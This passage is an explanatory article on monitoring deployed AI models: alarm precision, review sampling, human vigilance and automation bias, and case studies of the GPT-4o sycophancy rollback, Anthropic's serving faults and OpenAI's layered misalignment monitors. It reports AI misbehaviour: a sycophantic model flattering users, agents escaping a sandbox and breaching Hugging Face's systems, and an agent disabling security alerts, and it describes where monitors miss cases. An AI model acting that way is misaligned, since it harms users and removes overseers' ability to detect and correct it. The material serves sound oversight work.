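A slower and more thorough check can filter the alarms before they reach a person. For example, a second model might read the whole conversation and the tool log. If it confirms 90% of the real cases it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones, the numbers for a million conversations are:

| | Real cases | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the detector | 334 | 9,996 | 3.2% |
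| After the second check | 301 | 500 | 38% |

Staff now have 801 alarms to read instead of 10,330, but the system misses 51 real cases instead of 18. The second check rejected 33 of these. The detector missed the other 18, and the second check could not recover them because it examines only what the detector flags. A company with a cheap second check should therefore set the detector to flag too much rather than too little.

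The company should measure the second check's error rate on conversations that the detector has already flagged. A test on ordinary conversations might show that the check wrongly flags 5% of them, but the detector's false alarms tend to be more confusing cases. For instance, a customer reading out their own address may fool both the detector and the second check. If the second check wrongly confirmed 40% of the detector's false alarms, staff would receive about 4,000 of them and the precision would be only 7%.

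### Setting up the alarms

The company first takes the unit for each alarm, such as a reply, a conversation or a customer's account, from its written definition. The unit affects the number of alarms, because a detector that wrongly flags 1% of replies will wrongly flag 9.6% of ten-reply conversations if its mistakes are independent.

Some problems are visible only across all the running copies of the chatbot together. In the example, a million conversations produce about 10,330 alarms, and chance typically moves that total by about 100 either way. If the behaviour became twice as common, there would be 334 more alarms, too many to attribute to chance, even though 94% of all alarms would still be false. But a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.033% would add about as many, so somebody would have to read a sample to find out which had happened. The delivery company would need almost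 seven years to collect a million conversations, so this approach suits much larger services.

The next step is to set the threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm, according to how many alarms staff can check properly. A company with 100,000 conversations a day and time to check 200 can flag at most 0.2% of them, so its threshold is the 99.8th percentile of recent scores. Alarms tend to arrive in bursts, so a threshold that fills only half the available time on a normal day is safer. The company then runs the detector on real cases it already knows about. If only 40% of them score above the threshold, the manager can hire more reviewers, pay for a better detector or stop the chatbot from issuing refunds. Severe problems such as leaked addresses should have their own threshold and queue, so they never wait behind complaints about tone.

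A single fault can set off hundreds of alarms, so the software should group those that share a rule, model version, tool and time. Staff can then read a few examples from each group and make one decision for the whole group. They should choose the examples at random, because a large group of false alarms about a snowstorm may contain one real leak.

Staff also need to read a random sample of the conversations the detector did not flag, to estimate how many cases it misses. The detector in the example missed 18 cases among 989,670 unflagged conversations, so a sample of 5,000 has a 91% chance of containing none of them. By the rule of three, a sample of that size with no missed cases is still consistent with up to about 600 in total, in which case the detector would have caught only 36% of all cases.

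Staff can improve the estimate by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. They might read 1 in 10 of the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations and 1 in 1,000 of the rest, about 2,000 altogether. Each real case they find counts as 10 in the first group and 1,000 in the second, so a single find in the second group would add 1,000 to the estimate. The company can also plant invented cases in the traffic and count how many the detector catches, although this tests only the kinds of case that staff thought of.

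Finally, each alarm should include the rule the chatbot may have broken, the passage in question, the relevant log entries and the name of the person who decides how to respond. The company should set out in advance which steps the reader may take without asking, such as handing the conversation to a colleague or suspending refunds.

### People who watch for rare events

These calculations assume that the operator recognises a real case on seeing one. Psychologists have studied that assumption since the Second World War, when radar operators had to watch for faint signals for hours. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Norman Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, one per second, and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. This happened twelve times in each half hour. They missed about 16% of the double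 jumps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three. This decline is most relevant to someone who watches live conversations or a dashboard, because reviewing a queue is a more active task that requires a decision about every item.

The rarity of real cases is a problem for that reviewer too. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when 1% did. A queue with 3% precision falls between the last two conditions. Reading text may differ from searching pictures, but if the pattern holds, the second check saves time and also makes reviewers less likely to overlook real cases, because it raises precision to 38%.

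Some of those misses were hasty key presses. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) largely removed the effect by letting people correct their previous answer, although a later experiment by Wolfe's group found that people still often missed some kinds of rare target. Wolfe and colleagues also found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people stay alert to rare ones afterwards. The company could do the same by adding planted cases to the review queue and telling reviewers immediately whether they were right.

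People also rely too much on automatic aids, a tendency called automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct. Half of the students also had an aid that announced events that needed a response, but it failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed 41% of those six events, while students with only the gauges missed 3%. When the aid gave instructions that the gauges contradicted, students followed them about 65% of the time.

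Experience makes reviewers less likely to follow a wrong automated suggestion, but it does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read breast scans alongside a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. A reviewer who sees that an automated grader has marked a reply "harmless" is in a similar position, so the software should hide the grader's verdict until the reviewer has entered their own, at least for a random share of cases.

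Too many false alarms also make people respond less to alarms, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Experts examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when they had faced more unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. The nurses may have been busier as well as less trusting, and these explanations are hard to separate in such a study.

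An experiment by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995) isolates the effect of trust better. They told students that 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms in a computer task would be real. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be real. At 3% precision, operators who did the same would ignore 97% of alarms. A precision of 3% is far below the range tested, but the result is still a good reason not to send the detector's raw output to staff.

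### Whether reviewers agree

Even attentive reviewers often disagree about a model's replies. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, its paid reviewers agreed on which of two replies was better about 73% of the time (Ouyang et al., 2022). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) reported 81% agreement among people, excluding ties. Guessing would give 50% in both studies. Reviewers in these studies were judging preference, and they should agree more often on a factual question, such as whether a log contains a lookup.

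For rare problems, a high rate of agreement can be misleading. Imagine that two reviewers read the same 100 alarms, that each considers five of them real, and that they have only two of those in common. They agree on 94 alarms out of 100, but on only two of the eight that either of them considered real. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected if both reviewers gave their verdicts at random but at the same overall rates. With *p_o* at 0.94 and *p_e* at 0.905, κ is only 0.37, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The company can have two people read a tenth of its alarms independently and calculate κ for each definition. If κ is low, the owner should read the disputed cases and rewrite the definition, because improving the detector will not make the definition clearer.

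### Good metrics and uneasy testers

In April 2025 OpenAI overruled a warning from its own staff and released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning readier to tell people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

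The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One added an extra reward during reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and those users seemed to like it. Experienced staff chatted with the model in what the company informally calls vibe checks. Some said it felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. Staff had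 discussed that risk for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

OpenAI then released the update despite a few subjective doubts, mainly because test users had responded well and its other results were good. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI edited the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

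The A/B test was poor evidence against sycophancy, because people tend to like a model that agrees with them. Suppose, for illustration, that a sound update pleases its test users 70% of the time and a sycophantic one 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the good result should then have raised the company's estimate of the odds of sycophancy by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3.

The testers' unease is harder to assess. OpenAI says it made the wrong decision, but it does not report how often testers had felt the same about harmless updates, so the precision of this alarm is unknown. If testers had doubts about every third update, blocking all of those would be disruptive. A less disruptive response would be to delay the release for a few days while someone turned "slightly off" into a specific complaint and read a few hundred replies to check it.

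OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes another way to find problems nobody has listed, in which a reasoning model reads real conversations and looks for subtle signs that a reply did not help the user. For the delivery company, one such sign might be a customer who asks the same question again. OpenAI reports that this can work even when users do not realise anything is wrong, which is necessary for catching sycophancy.

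### Three faults that looked like noise

A few months later Anthropic had the opposite problem, when users complained but its measurements did not show why. In early August 2025 some users reported that Claude's replies had become worse, and the company could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. By late August the reports were so frequent that it opened an investigation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate faults in the systems that serve the model.

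The first fault began on 5 August, when the software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first it affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests over its servers sharply increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Some users therefore got bad results repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

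On 25 August a faulty setting on one type of chip began to give high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some people who asked questions in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some programs the models wrote had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected three models, one of them until 2 September.

The remaining fault also came from an update in late August, and it was the hardest to diagnose. Claude's software finds the most probable tokens before it draws one, and it used an approximate method to save time. In some configurations and at some batch sizes, that method returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the problem until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault came and went depending on which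 operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and found complaints about Opus 3 that fitted it. Anthropic could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

Anthropic's benchmarks did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A small share of bad responses also has little effect on an average. If the 0.8% of requests sent to the wrong servers were answered correctly 60% of the time instead of 90%, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.24 percentage points. Anthropic would have to grade about 250,000 requests from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop. In the worst hour, accuracy would fall by 4.8 points, and about 740 requests from each period would be enough.

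Comparing the two groups of servers would be far more efficient. With the same invented accuracies, about 30 graded requests from each group would probably reveal the difference. But the logs must record which server handled each request, and an engineer must first think of the server as a possible cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. A list of all recent changes next to the graph of complaints would have made the connection easier to see.

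How widespread the fault appears also depends on whether we count requests or users. It affected at most 16% of requests in any hour, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even at a constant rate of 0.8%, with each message routed independently, someone who sent 45 messages would have had a 30% chance of being affected.

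Privacy rules, which limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported, also slowed the investigation. According to Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced on 12 September that it had found the causes and closed the incident on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared. Anthropic has since developed tests that separate working systems from broken ones more reliably, added a check for unexpected characters, and decided to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. A test on a separate, correctly configured copy would not have found the routing fault. Anthropic also asked users to keep reporting problems, because specific examples had helped it isolate the causes.

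### How developers monitor their models now

By late 2026 the main developers had moved much of the watching to other models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out a system with four automated layers before a person becomes involved. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* describe what each layer does:

| Layer | What it examines |
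|---|---|
| Activation probes | Patterns in the agent's internal activity, using small, cheap classifiers |
| Reviewer model | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
| Investigating agent | The agent's full history, with the option of running code in isolation to check evidence |
| Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript compared with network logs and other records |

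The probes are designed to flag too much, since later layers can discard false alarms. OpenAI does not yet know how well they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the activity they do not flag. In the earlier example, this sample would contain about one of the 18 missed cases, and 40% of the time it would contain none. If the probes could not detect the behaviour at all, all 352 cases would go unflagged and the sample would contain about 18 of them. The audit is therefore much better at finding behaviour that the probes miss entirely than at measuring how often they miss behaviour they usually catch, provided that the reviewer model can recognise the behaviour.

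For its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its employees' use of the programming agent Codex, OpenAI skips the probes and sends everything to the reviewer model. The model reviews the work at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. Because a single turn can last a long time, OpenAI is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes. It also uses separate agents to investigate security incidents that may need immediate action, such as an agent escaping its sandbox, and alignment behaviour worth studying. This keeps interesting but harmless cases out of the urgent queue.

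OpenAI tested the system on the records of the Hugging Face incident. According to its announcement, quoted in РБК-Україна's *ШІ може зламати систему зсередини*, the new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. The system also caught a real incident in September 2026, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

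The September alert is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to the incident it replayed. Neither success shows how often false alarms occur, although a response time of three minutes suggests that the staff were not overwhelmed by them. The July incident began in a set of cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors, so no alert threshold would have helped. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that monitoring now covers most internal and external uses of its frontier models, including every internal use that involves tools.

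Alarm counts from such monitoring are hard to compare over time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that users and tasks change, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that a safeguard which blocks an action also hides what the model would have done next. A fall in the number of alarms may therefore mean that the model has improved, that people are giving it easier work, or that the monitor is missing more failures. The company can separate these explanations by rerunning the monitor on a fixed set of old conversations and checking a new sample of unflagged ones.

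Developers also worry that reading a model's output and written reasoning will catch less as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has shifted from its long-term effort to explain models fully to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

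Alarms can also fail to reach the people who need them. OpenAI describes an agent that a user had told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled the security alerts. The delivery company should send its alarms through a channel that the chatbot cannot change, and trigger a test alarm every day so that staff will notice if the alarms stop working.
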